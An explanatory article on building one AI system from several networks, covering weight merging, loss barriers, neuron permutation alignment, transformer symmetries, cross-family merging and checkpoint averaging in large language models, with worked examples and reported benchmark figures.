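# Combining AI agents into one by weight merging, checkpoint averaging and ensembles

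## What does it mean to combine several AI agents into one?

Weight merging, checkpoint averaging and ensembling are techniques for building one AI system out of several trained neural networks. Developers use them to combine a model that is good at mathematics with one that is good at programming, to improve the result of a long training run, or to get steadier answers from several imperfect models. Theorists of cooperation use "merging" for a different idea, that two agents with different aims might settle a conflict by becoming one agent that serves both. The engineering techniques could work for developers' purposes and still be useless for settling such conflicts, so it helps to know exactly what each technique combines.

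### Networks, policies and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It passes input numbers through layers of simple processing units to produce other numbers, such as the probability that a photograph shows a cat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that each connection between two units has a strength, or weight. The network can be written as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output and θ the full list of weights. Two networks with the same architecture (the same layout of layers and connections) and the same θ compute the same function. Everything a network gains from training is stored in θ, which is why people might try to combine networks by doing arithmetic on their weights.

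During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and shifts every weight slightly to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Language models are trained in several stages. Pre-training on huge amounts of text takes weeks or months and produces a base model, the common starting point for later versions. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower material, such as radiology reports. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely.

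The term "policy" also comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a system built on a neural network, the weights determine the policy. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The policy is the list of probabilities the network computes for all the tokens it could produce.

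Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps track of progress and loops until the task is done. The model has no memory of anything after training, so notes from earlier work usually sit in files or databases that the harness manages. Averaging the weights of two agents' models therefore doesn't combine their notes, tools or standing instructions, which have to be combined separately.

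Models can also be combined without changing their networks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) covers agents in which one harness runs several models and picks which one acts at each step. From the outside, this looks like a single agent.

### Four ways to get one system from several

Weight merging computes one set of weights from the weights of several parent models. The simplest version is a weighted average:

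merged weights = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

The shares λ are zero or more and add up to 1. With two parents and equal shares, a weight of 0.8 in one parent and 0.2 in the other becomes 0.5, and the same happens at every position in the network. The parents must therefore have the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart. They nearly always come from the same base model too, because networks trained separately can store the same feature in different places, and averaging then mixes unrelated features. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a merged model costs no more to run than any one of its parents, which is what makes merging attractive.

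Checkpoint averaging applies the same arithmetic to saved states of a single training run. Song and Zheng trace the wider practice of merging partly to stochastic weight averaging, a 2018 method of this kind that produced networks that did better on new data. Because the saved states are all versions of one network, averaging them hardly counts as combining distinct agents.

An ensemble keeps all the networks and combines their outputs. For language models, *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) averages the probabilities of the next token. If one model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, an equal-share ensemble gives it 0.7. An ensemble averages the outputs after each network has run, whereas a merge averages the weights beforehand, and the results generally differ. An ensemble of ten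 models has to run all ten for every token.

The last option is to train a new model, either by distillation or by joint training. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of one or more "teachers". In a version that many laboratories now use, the student writes its own answers and the teacher for that subject supplies the target probabilities for each token. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an industrial case with twelve specialist teachers, for skills from mathematics to web search and safety, and one deployable student. In joint training, developers need no specialists. They pool the training data for every skill and train one model on all of it.

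| Method | Same architecture? | Shared base model? | Data needed | Computing power to build | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight merging | Yes | Nearly always | None for a plain average | Minutes of arithmetic | One model |
| Checkpoint averaging | Yes, automatically | Yes, the same run | None beyond the run itself | Minutes of arithmetic | One model |
| Ensemble | No, but pooling token probabilities needs a shared vocabulary | No | None for equal shares | None | Every parent |
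| Distillation | No, with the same proviso about vocabulary | No, though it helps | Prompts for each skill | A training run, with the teachers running as well | One model |
| Joint training | Does not arise | Does not arise | Training data for every skill | A longer training run | One model |

In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing time most of these methods take. They trained five specialists (mathematics, science, coding, instruction following, and office tasks with tools) from one model of four billion weights. This took 5,220 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip. Merging the five took minutes, while distilling them into one student took another 741 GPU-hours. Joint reinforcement learning on the pooled data took 3,042 GPU-hours in total, since it skipped the specialists. Which method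 takes the least computing time depends on whether the specialists already exist, and on public model-sharing sites they often do.

The methods in the table can overlap or be combined. Lotfi and colleagues distilled an ensemble into a single model, so only one network had to run, but this roughly doubled the computation needed for optimisation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) merges first and then distils, with the merged model as the student. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) merges models using data but no training. It records the inputs each layer of a specialist receives while the specialist processes its own answers, then solves directly for the merged weights that best reproduce each specialist's response to those inputs.

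### Abilities and goals

"Merging two agents" can mean making one model with the abilities of both, or making one agent that pursues some combination of their goals. A merge can easily do one without the other. Suppose one agent negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller. A merged model might know everything both of them knew about the trade and still bargain only for the buyer. Another might weigh the two sides' interests evenly but bargain worse than either original agent.

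For abilities there is a simple test: run the combined model on each parent's tasks. The score needs two reference points, namely what the parent achieves and what the model achieved before any specialist training. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, turn this into a single figure, the recovery rate:

recovery = (combined model − starting model) / (specialists − starting model)

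Each term is an average score over all the skills, and the specialists' term counts each specialist's score only on its own skill. A recovery of 100% means the combined model matches the specialists on average, and 0% means combining them produced no gain.

Chang and colleagues ran such a test on five specialists, all made from one model that handles both text and images. The science and mathematics specialist scored 72.9 in its own field, but specialising had cut its score at finding the right item on a computer screen from the starting model's 51.3 to 15.9. An equal-share merge of all five specialists scored 67.5 in science and mathematics and 77.0 at finding items on a screen. In every field, the merge scored between the starting model and the best specialist. Averaged over the five fields, the starting model scored 58.1, the best specialists 70.9 and the merge 67.6, so the merge closed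 about 74% of the gap without any training.

Merging did much worse for Liang and colleagues, whose six specialists had moved a long way from their common checkpoint. The best of three merging methods recovered 42.3% of the specialists' gain, while the team's own distillation recipe recovered 97.0%. Plain averaging recovered 24.1% overall, but its general reasoning score was 74.40, below the starting checkpoint's 75.26.

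Scores therefore have to be compared skill by skill. Yang and colleagues report a merged model that averages 61.1 over seven benchmarks, against 59.8 and 53.6 for the mathematics and coding specialists it was merged from. Its average is higher because it is weak in neither mathematics nor coding, but it still scores below the mathematics specialist on one of the hardest mathematics tests, 38.3 to 43.3.

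Whether a combined model has gained an ability also depends on what counts as having one. Wu and colleagues found that their merged, distilled and jointly trained models all beat the starting model on competition mathematics when each model had one attempt per problem. When each had 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer, the difference disappeared. The combined models more reliably solved problems that the starting model could already solve occasionally, but the researchers found no sign that they could solve new ones.

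Goals need a different sort of test, one where the parents would choose differently. Suppose one travel agent books the cheapest trip and another books the fastest. If the cheapest trip on a route is also the fastest, both parents book it, so seeing the merged agent book it too doesn't show which goal it has. A better test is a route with a slow, cheap bus, a fast, expensive flight, and a train that is between them in both speed and price. A merged agent that always books the bus has one parent's goal. If it books the bus on half the days and the flight on the others, it alternates between the parents' behaviours. Booking the train, which neither parent would do, suggests a compromise, but a merged agent with damaged weights could also book it by accident. Better evidence of a compromise would be choices that shift sensibly as prices and travel times change. How much money an hour should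 be worth to such an agent is a question about combining utility functions (numerical scorings of outcomes whose expected value an agent tries to maximise), which has its own theory.

With some older AI systems, nobody had to infer the goals. Programmers gave agents in the "belief-desire-intention" tradition explicit goals, as van Duijn and colleagues recount, so anyone who wanted to join two such agents could at least begin by reading both lists. A language model has no separate list of goals. The same weights determine its grammar, its knowledge of chemistry and its choices, and nobody can point to the portion that holds the goals. A developer can write a goal into the prompt, but whether the model pursues it, and what happens when it conflicts with habits from training, still depends on the weights. So observers have to infer a model's goals largely from what it does.

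That inference is shaky. Biologists can safely assume that an animal is trying to feed or flee, but whether a language model has drives, and what they are, is disputed, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals. They had a language model steer through small mazes to a target square. In some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing, and they never gave the model the goal of collecting keys. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

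Arghal and colleagues also warn that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill, not because it lacks the goal. If averaging has damaged a merged model's ability to plan, its choices will change, and an observer could easily mistake the damage for new priorities. Its abilities should therefore be tested first. Looking inside the network can help a little. The same team decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the target. But they knew the target in advance, and an observer of a merged agent would not.

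A test similar to the travel test already exists for the values that language models express. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave models scenarios in which two values conflict, selected those that produced the most disagreement, and counted which values each model's answers favoured. Models from the same company tended to favour the same values, so the method does detect differences between potential parents. However, the answers depend on how the models are asked. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' replies to an abstract questionnaire and to concrete dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the models gave less priority to broad concerns and more to established practice, personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand. *Characterizing When Language Models Take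 Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that earlier studies also found that models' priorities have a structure, but that it varies with the method used to elicit them. A comparison between a merged model and its parents is therefore only fair if all of them face the same situations in the same format, and situations that require a decision are more useful than a questionnaire.

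## Why does averaging weights work for some networks and fail for others?

Weight merging can fail even for networks with only two neurons. A ReLU neuron, a very common type, multiplies its input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose network A has two such neurons, with input weights 1 and −1, and adds up their outputs (so both output weights are 1). The neurons output 3 and 0 for the input 3, and 0 and 3 for the input −3, so the total is 3 in both cases. Network A computes |x|, the absolute value of its input.

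Network B is the same network with its neurons in the opposite order, so its input weights are −1 and 1. It also computes |x|. But averaging A and B position by position gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. Swapping B's neurons before averaging makes the two sets of weights match exactly, so their average computes |x|.

Large networks have the same problem on a far greater scale. Which neuron in a layer does which job depends on the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples, not on the task. For a network with three layers of 512 neurons, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings of the neurons that all compute the same function. Two separate training runs will almost never arrive at the same ordering, and averaging two separately trained control policies can fail for this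 reason alone, whatever their goals.

### Loss barriers

If B has the share λ in a merge and A has the rest, raising λ from 0 to 1 moves the merged weights along a straight line from A to B. In the example, the merged network computes |1 − 2λ| × |x|. Its output is half the right answer at λ = 0.25 and zero at λ = 0.5, and it recovers on the way to B. The loss barrier measures how bad the worst point on the line is:

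barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks, and L is the loss on some chosen data. If the loss is the squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, both parents have a loss of 0 and the midpoint has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. Two networks are "linearly mode connected" when the barrier between them is about zero. (A mode is a low point of the loss, where training settles.)

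Song and Zheng define the barrier slightly differently, subtracting the larger of the parents' losses instead of their average, which makes no difference if the two losses are equal. A barrier of zero means only that merging does no damage on the chosen data, not that the merged network can do anything its parents couldn't.

In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the error along the straight line between the weights of two VGG-16 networks reached 90%, the same as random guessing. For two newer designs it reached 80% and 66%. The team then looked for a path made of two straight segments with one bend. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path, measured the loss there and moved the bend to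 reduce it. The error along the finished path was nearly constant.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found similar paths using a method from chemistry that places a chain of points between two networks and moves each point toward lower loss. The networks were different solutions, since on the more modern designs no two shared more than 70% of their mistakes. Finding one path took about as much computation as training a network. These results suggest that good solutions form one connected region instead of many separate valleys. The paths don't help with averaging two networks, because the average lies on the straight line between them and not on the path.

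Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked when error stays low along the straight line between two networks' weights. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. They then measured the error along the line between the finished copies, counting a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. Identical starting weights were enough only for the smallest network. When they copied the larger networks before any training, the error along the line rose to the level of guessing.

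Copies of a network became connectable after a short period of shared training. This took 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small classifier, and 1.5% for VGG-16. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, needed 20% and 16%. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result, so the team repeated the test on the two smaller networks and gave the copies a full-length training run after the split, however late it came. The results were the same.

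### Why a shared base model usually helps

Fine-tuning starts after pre-training, long after the early points that Frankle and colleagues identified. By then most neurons have stable functions, which fine-tuning adjusts but does not reassign. The fifth neuron in one fine-tuned version therefore still corresponds to the fifth neuron in another, so the neurons don't need to be reordered before averaging.

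Distance matters too. Song and Zheng give a bound on the damage that equal-share averaging can do:

L(average) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

K is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. If the slope can only change slowly, the loss can't rise far between two nearby low points. Doubling the distance quadruples the largest possible rise. K is hard to know for a real network and may be large, so the formula explains a tendency but can't predict whether a particular merge will work. The tendency fits the results of Liang and colleagues, whose specialists had moved far from their common checkpoint and merged badly.

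Frankle and colleagues trained both copies on the same data, whereas people who merge fine-tuned models usually want to combine different training. *Model Merging*, a 2025 conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, describes a 2020 experiment that addresses this case. Neyshabur and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet consistently removed the barriers between networks later fine-tuned on photographs, clip art or quick drawings. *Deep Model Merging*, a 2024 survey by Khan, Nief and colleagues, concludes that networks sharing a large part of their training tend to lie in the same low-loss region and generally need no alignment. It also reports that plain averaging consistently fails once the training data or training paths have diverged.

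However, sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that averaging will work. Ainsworth and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which fine-tuned networks were not linearly connected. Song and Zheng describe a possible reason, which is that networks that rely on different features to do the same task can't be joined by a straight path. For example, one classifier might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. Methods built on task vectors (the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of its base) depend on the fine-tuned models staying close enough to combine.

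### Putting the neurons in the same order

For networks with no shared training, the example of |x| suggests a remedy: reorder one network's neurons to match the other's, then average. When a neuron moves, its incoming and outgoing weights have to move with it. If W₁ holds the weights into a layer, b₁ the constants that its neurons add, and W₂ the weights out of it, the reordered versions are

W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

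where P is a permutation matrix, a grid of 0s and 1s that only changes the order of a list. The network's outputs stay exactly the same.

*The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that there is probably no barrier between networks trained on the same task by stochastic gradient descent, once the order of their neurons is accounted for. Stochastic gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting weights on small random batches of examples. The formal version of the conjecture, which *REPAIR* (2022) reproduces, covers only sufficiently wide networks, meaning those with enough neurons per layer.

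A conjecture that a good ordering exists doesn't say how to find it. Ainsworth and colleagues supplied three algorithms:

- **Activation matching** runs both networks on the same data and pairs neurons that respond alike. On the inputs 2 and −3, A's first neuron outputs 2 and 0, and so does B's second, so the algorithm pairs them. Finding the best overall pairing in a layer is like assigning workers to jobs, a problem that computers solve quickly.
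- **Weight matching** needs no data. It pairs neurons that have similar weights, but the best order for one layer depends on the order in the layers on either side, and no efficient method is known for finding the best combination. The algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. This usually takes seconds to a few minutes.
- **Learned matching** searches for the ordering that gives the midpoint the lowest loss. It needs data and a training loop, and it is much the most expensive.

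All three matching methods removed the barrier between simple networks trained on handwritten digits. Learned matching gave the best results overall, but weight matching came surprisingly close without using any data. On CIFAR-10, weight matching eliminated the barrier between two ResNet-20 networks, but only when the networks were much wider than standard. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

One of their experiments comes closer to combining different abilities. They split CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of pictures, into two sets. The first had 20% of the examples from fifty of the classes and 80% of those from the other fifty, and the second had the reverse. They trained a network on each set and merged the two with weight matching. On the combined test data, the merged network had a lower loss than either parent because its probabilities were better calibrated, but it was no more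 accurate. An ensemble of the parents did better, and so did a single network trained on all the data.

The conjecture has held up only in part. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed sets of weights that no reordering can connect, so the effect depends on how training finds solutions and not on the architecture alone. They also found no suitable orderings for narrow networks or early in training, though a failed search can't refute the conjecture because nobody can check every ordering. Still, *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks, a standard type for images, even after reordering. When training took large steps, it seemed to reach solutions that differed by more than their ordering. Theoretical results are also mixed. Song and Zheng cite a proof that sufficiently wide two-layer networks are linearly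 connected with high probability, but *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds that in some two-layer networks the barrier falls, rises and then falls again as width increases.

Some of the remaining barrier arises because matched neurons respond similarly but not identically, so their averaged signal varies less than the originals. If two neurons vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, their average has only three quarters of the variance, and this shrinkage can build up from layer to layer. *REPAIR* rescales the signals inside the merged network to restore their normal spread. This requires running some data through the networks but not retraining the weights.

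Merging more than two networks is harder still. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence concerns pairs. Any two networks may have an ordering that connects them, but the ordering that aligns C with A may not align it with B. But the paper also finds that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider. Ainsworth and colleagues had proposed aligning each network in turn with the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may be a bad network, and so a poor target for alignment. It proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one, which takes more computation.

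Another option is to merge only part of each network. ZipIt!, a method Khan and colleagues describe, uses unlabelled data to find units that respond alike, then merges those and leaves the rest separate. It can handle networks trained independently for different tasks, but anything it keeps separate makes the merged network larger.

### Transformers can differ in more than order

Today's language models are transformers, and reordering neurons alone doesn't align them well. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because a transformer's weights can change in many other ways without affecting its outputs.

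Much of the freedom to change a transformer's weights without changing its behaviour comes from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Rotating this list as a vector in hundreds of dimensions, and adjusting every layer's reading and writing weights to match, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Two separately trained transformers may therefore store the same information in different directions, and reordering their units cannot correct this.

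Attention heads, which fetch information from other positions in the text, add more ways to change the weights without changing what the network computes. How strongly a head attends to each position depends on the product of two weight matrices, so doubling one and halving the other has no effect. Theus and colleagues therefore match heads by comparing such products instead of the separate matrices. A head can also be split into two weaker copies whose combined output is the same.

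The team trained small transformers from separate random starts and measured the barrier under different kinds of alignment. The image models classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, and the language models learned from a collection of books.

| Alignment before averaging | What it needs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | Data | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
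| Weight matching, with rotation | Nothing beyond the weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only in the residual stream | Data and training | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | Data and training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The language figures are easier to understand as probabilities. With the usual natural-logarithm loss, a barrier of 4.35 means that the worst merge on the line typically assigns the correct next token about 1/77 of the probability that its parents assign. At 0.41, it assigns about two thirds, which is a large improvement but would still be a serious loss of quality in a working language model.

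Learned matching improves on weight matching mostly by finding a better rotation of the residual stream. When the team compared the alignments, learning had barely changed the ordering of neurons and heads found by weight matching, but it had kept improving the rotation. Better ways to estimate the rotation from the weights alone might therefore make the data unnecessary.

The same approach can join models of different widths, because a narrow model can be rewritten as a wider one that computes the same function. Theus and colleagues aligned an image model that has 256 numbers in its residual stream to one that has 512. The loss rose noticeably when the merge gave most of the weight to the narrow model, but there was no barrier when it favoured the wide one.

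These results show that two separately trained transformers can be much more alike than their raw weights suggest. But the models had only six layers, and the two models in each pair had learned the same task, so the results don't show that alignment can join models with different skills or that it works at the size of commercial language models. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) likewise describes linear connectivity as typically failing between raw weights but often appearing once symmetries are taken into account.

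### Merging models from different families

Language models from different companies often differ in their number of layers, the sizes of their weight matrices and their vocabularies, so reordering and rotation may not be enough to match them up. Recent methods avoid this problem by averaging something other than the raw weights, and most of them need further training.

*Model Merging via Averaged Representational Similarity*, presented in 2026 by Wang, Subramaniam and colleagues, averages the similarities between examples. A network turns each example into a list of numbers, and the dot product of two lists measures how alike the network treats the two examples. Reordering or rotating all of a network's lists in the same way doesn't change these products, so tables of them from separately trained networks can be compared directly. The team averaged the tables of models trained on separate,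 skewed sets of data, then trained a new student network to reproduce the averaged table. They report consistent gains, but the method needs examples and a training run, so it is closer to distillation than to weight merging.

*LS-Merge* (Soro, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the weights. It trains an autoencoder on the weights of language models. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses data into a short code and one that expands the code again. To merge two models, the method encodes both, shifts and stretches one model's codes to match the average and spread of the other's, averages the two sets of codes, and decodes the result into weights. Training the autoencoder requires no text, though the team used test scores to compare different shares of each model in the average.

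Mixing 10% of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, into Google's Gemma-3-1B slightly raised Gemma's scores on three tests. Its score rose from 56.83 to 57.75 on WinoGrande, which tests common sense, from 42.78 to 43.34 on ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and from 49.07 to 50.10 on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage. But Llama alone scored 61.56 on WinoGrande and 61.62 on HellaSwag, so it would have been a better choice than the merged model for those two skills.

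The gains may not have come from Llama. In another experiment, with a different test set-up, Soro and colleagues encoded only Gemma-3-1B, drew several slightly different codes for it, and averaged them. This raised its HellaSwag score from 28.70 to 31.16. Encoding and averaging can therefore improve a model slightly without a second model, so a small gain from a cross-family merge is weak evidence that knowledge has moved from one model to the other.

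*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of transfer. Its method leaves both models' main weights unchanged and works with adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. It pairs parts of a Qwen model (from Alibaba) with parts of a Llama model that have the same function. A separate network then takes both adapters as input and computes a correction to the Llama adapter. This network must first be trained on a small mixture of examples from the tasks.

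The tasks involved picking out names, relations and types of things from text. Performance was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed items and false ones. Llama with the fused adapter averaged 71.38, compared with 63.15 for FuseLLM, an earlier method based on distillation, and about 41 to 42 for two methods that pooled the models' outputs. An ordinary merge of specialists that all shared the Llama base scored 67.60, so bringing in a different model family gained less than four points. Llama models fine-tuned separately for each task averaged 78.42.

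On the vehicle dataset, one of the six, the fused model scored 86.71, between the Llama specialist's 79.47 and the Qwen specialist's 98.90. Some of Qwen's advantage probably carried over, although the training examples could also have helped. On a dataset of relations in newspaper text, the fused model scored 62.26, far below the 91.00 of a Llama specialist trained for it.

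## What does averaging checkpoints of the same model do?

Checkpoints from a single training run don't need aligning, and late in training there is usually no loss barrier between them. Their average is often better than any one of them, mostly because averaging cancels noise.

### How averaging removes noise

Training on small random batches gives noisy estimates of the slope of the loss, so late in training the weights jitter around the lowest point instead of settling there. Take a single weight w, measured from its best value. Near the minimum, the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl:

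excess loss = (h/2) × w²

Here h is the curvature, which is larger for a steeper bowl. If w has a random error with mean zero and variance s², the expected excess loss is hs²/2. Averaging N checkpoints with independent errors divides the variance by N, so the expected excess loss falls to hs²/(2N).

If h = 2, the excess loss is w². Suppose four checkpoints have errors of 3, −1, −2 and 2. Their losses are 9, 1, 4 and 4, but their errors average 0.5, so the merged model's loss is 0.25. With s² = 4, the expected loss is 4 for one checkpoint, 1 for an average of four and 0.4 for an average of ten.

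Neighbouring checkpoints gain less, because a checkpoint inherits part of the previous one's error. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, work out how much less. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A step multiplies the old error by 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise, so a fraction ε = (1 − ηh)ᵀ of the old error remains after T steps. The variance of an average of N checkpoints saved T steps apart is then at most

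(s²/N) × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

If ηh = 0.01, about 37% of the error remains after 100 steps, so averaging ten checkpoints saved 100 steps apart reduces the error only about as much as averaging five independent ones. If the checkpoints are saved 500 steps apart, less than 1% remains from one to the next, and averaging ten works nearly as well as averaging ten independent ones.

Wide spacing also has a drawback, because the model is still improving. Zhou and colleagues picture the loss as a river valley with steep walls, where the weights bounce from wall to wall while drifting slowly downstream. On a small GPT-2 language model, the midpoint between two checkpoints saved 500 steps apart had a clearly lower loss than either. Between successive eight-checkpoint averages, the loss fell steadily, which suggests that averaging had removed most of the bouncing. But an average of past positions lies upstream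 of the latest one, and very old checkpoints pull it further upstream.

### From running averages to stochastic weight averaging

The idea is older than deep learning. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) traces it to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990 on convex problems, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. Polyak–Ruppert averaging keeps a running mean of every point that training visits:

w̄ₜ = w̄ₜ₋₁ + (wₜ − w̄ₜ₋₁)/t

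A neural network's early weights are far from its final ones, so developers usually average only the later part of a run. Another option is an exponential moving average, which gradually forgets old weights:

mₜ = αwₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁

In an exponential moving average with α = 0.2, the latest checkpoint counts for 20% of the average, the previous one for 16% and the one before that for 12.8%. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, this removes as much noise as a plain average of nine checkpoints.

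Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). They train a network for all or most of its normal schedule, then continue with a learning rate that stays constant or repeatedly drops and jumps back up. They add the weights to a plain running average after each pass through the data, or at each low point of the learning rate. Ten extra passes through ImageNet with this method improved accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points on three standard networks.

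The averaged network often had a slightly higher training loss than the ordinary one but did better on new data, so noise reduction doesn't fully explain these gains. Izmailov and colleagues argue that ordinary training stops near the edge of a wide, flat region of low loss, while the average is nearer the middle. The region is slightly shifted for new data, so a point near the middle is more likely to still have a low loss. When they moved the weights in random directions, the averaged network's error rose more slowly, as this explanation predicts.

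### Checkpoint averaging in large language models

Developers more often remove the jitter by lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, which is called decay. They then have to decide when to start decaying, and the run is awkward to extend afterwards. Averaging checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate could avoid both problems.

Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance tested checkpoint averaging on models with up to 200 billion weights (*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, 2025). Most were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Averaging raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. The team also split a training run of the smaller model into two branches, one with a constant learning rate and one with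 a decaying rate, and trained each on 250 billion more tokens. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch performed much better than the decayed branch at first and about as well later.

The best spacing between checkpoints was about 4 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights, 8 billion tokens for one with 13 billion weights and 80 billion tokens for one with 100 billion weights. Averaging fifteen checkpoints scored nearly one point higher than averaging three, and Li and colleagues settled on ten as a compromise. Early in training, an average of widely spaced checkpoints was worse than the latest checkpoint, probably because it included weights from before training had stabilised.

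Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show why averaging can replace decay. Suppose training starts from θ₀ and makes the changes u₁, u₂ and u₃ between four successive checkpoints. Their average is

θ₀ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

When checkpoints are averaged equally, later changes count for less, much as they would if the learning rate had fallen linearly. Unequal shares can imitate other decay curves. The successive changes are scaled by w₁, w₂, …, wₖ if the starting checkpoint gets a share of 1 − w₁, the checkpoint after change j gets wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁, and the last checkpoint gets wₖ.

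The team took a model with 16.3 billion weights that had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, and trained two branches of it on another 400 billion, one with a decaying learning rate and one with a constant rate. The decayed branch had a mean score of 62.67 over a set of benchmarks, and the model merged from the constant-rate branch's checkpoints had a mean of 63.95. After identical fine-tuning, the scores were 62.90 and 64.07. The merged model did better on the benchmarks even though its language-modelling loss was slightly higher than the decayed model's, at 0.697 against 0.675.

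The length of training the average covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints or their spacing. Within a window of 80 billion tokens, one checkpoint scored 60.33, two 62.77, four 63.36, eight 63.78 and sixteen 63.63. The noise formula predicts such small gains after the first few checkpoints.

The match with decay is only approximate, because a run with a smaller learning rate would have visited different weights and so made different changes. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, derive shares that reproduce a decayed run exactly if the loss is quadratic and training follows its exact slope. For three checkpoints and a linear decay, the shares are 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9 instead of a third each. They tested these shares on two public models, with 3 and 9 billion weights, using windows of 5 to 40 checkpoints. The merged models beat the latest checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons,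 but beat the best checkpoint for each task in only 147. Compared with the simpler shares of Tian and colleagues, their shares gave mixed results on short windows and did better on longer ones.

Averaging helps less when the learning rate has already fallen. Tian and colleagues gained nothing by merging checkpoints from a decayed run, or by decaying a merged model. Zhou and colleagues found that the advantage of plain averaging shrank as the rate fell. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small gains from merging after decay, and only in German. In the noise formula, decay has already made s² small, so averaging has little noise left to remove.

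Developers of released models also average checkpoints. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints of pre-training, which were about 1.6 billion tokens apart. According to the report, the average was consistently better than any of the six. *SwaFlow* (2026) covers a less common kind of model, a flow language model with 3 billion weights, trained without any decay. A moving average of its saved checkpoints lowered its loss on unseen text from 1.006 to 0.968.

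### Model soups

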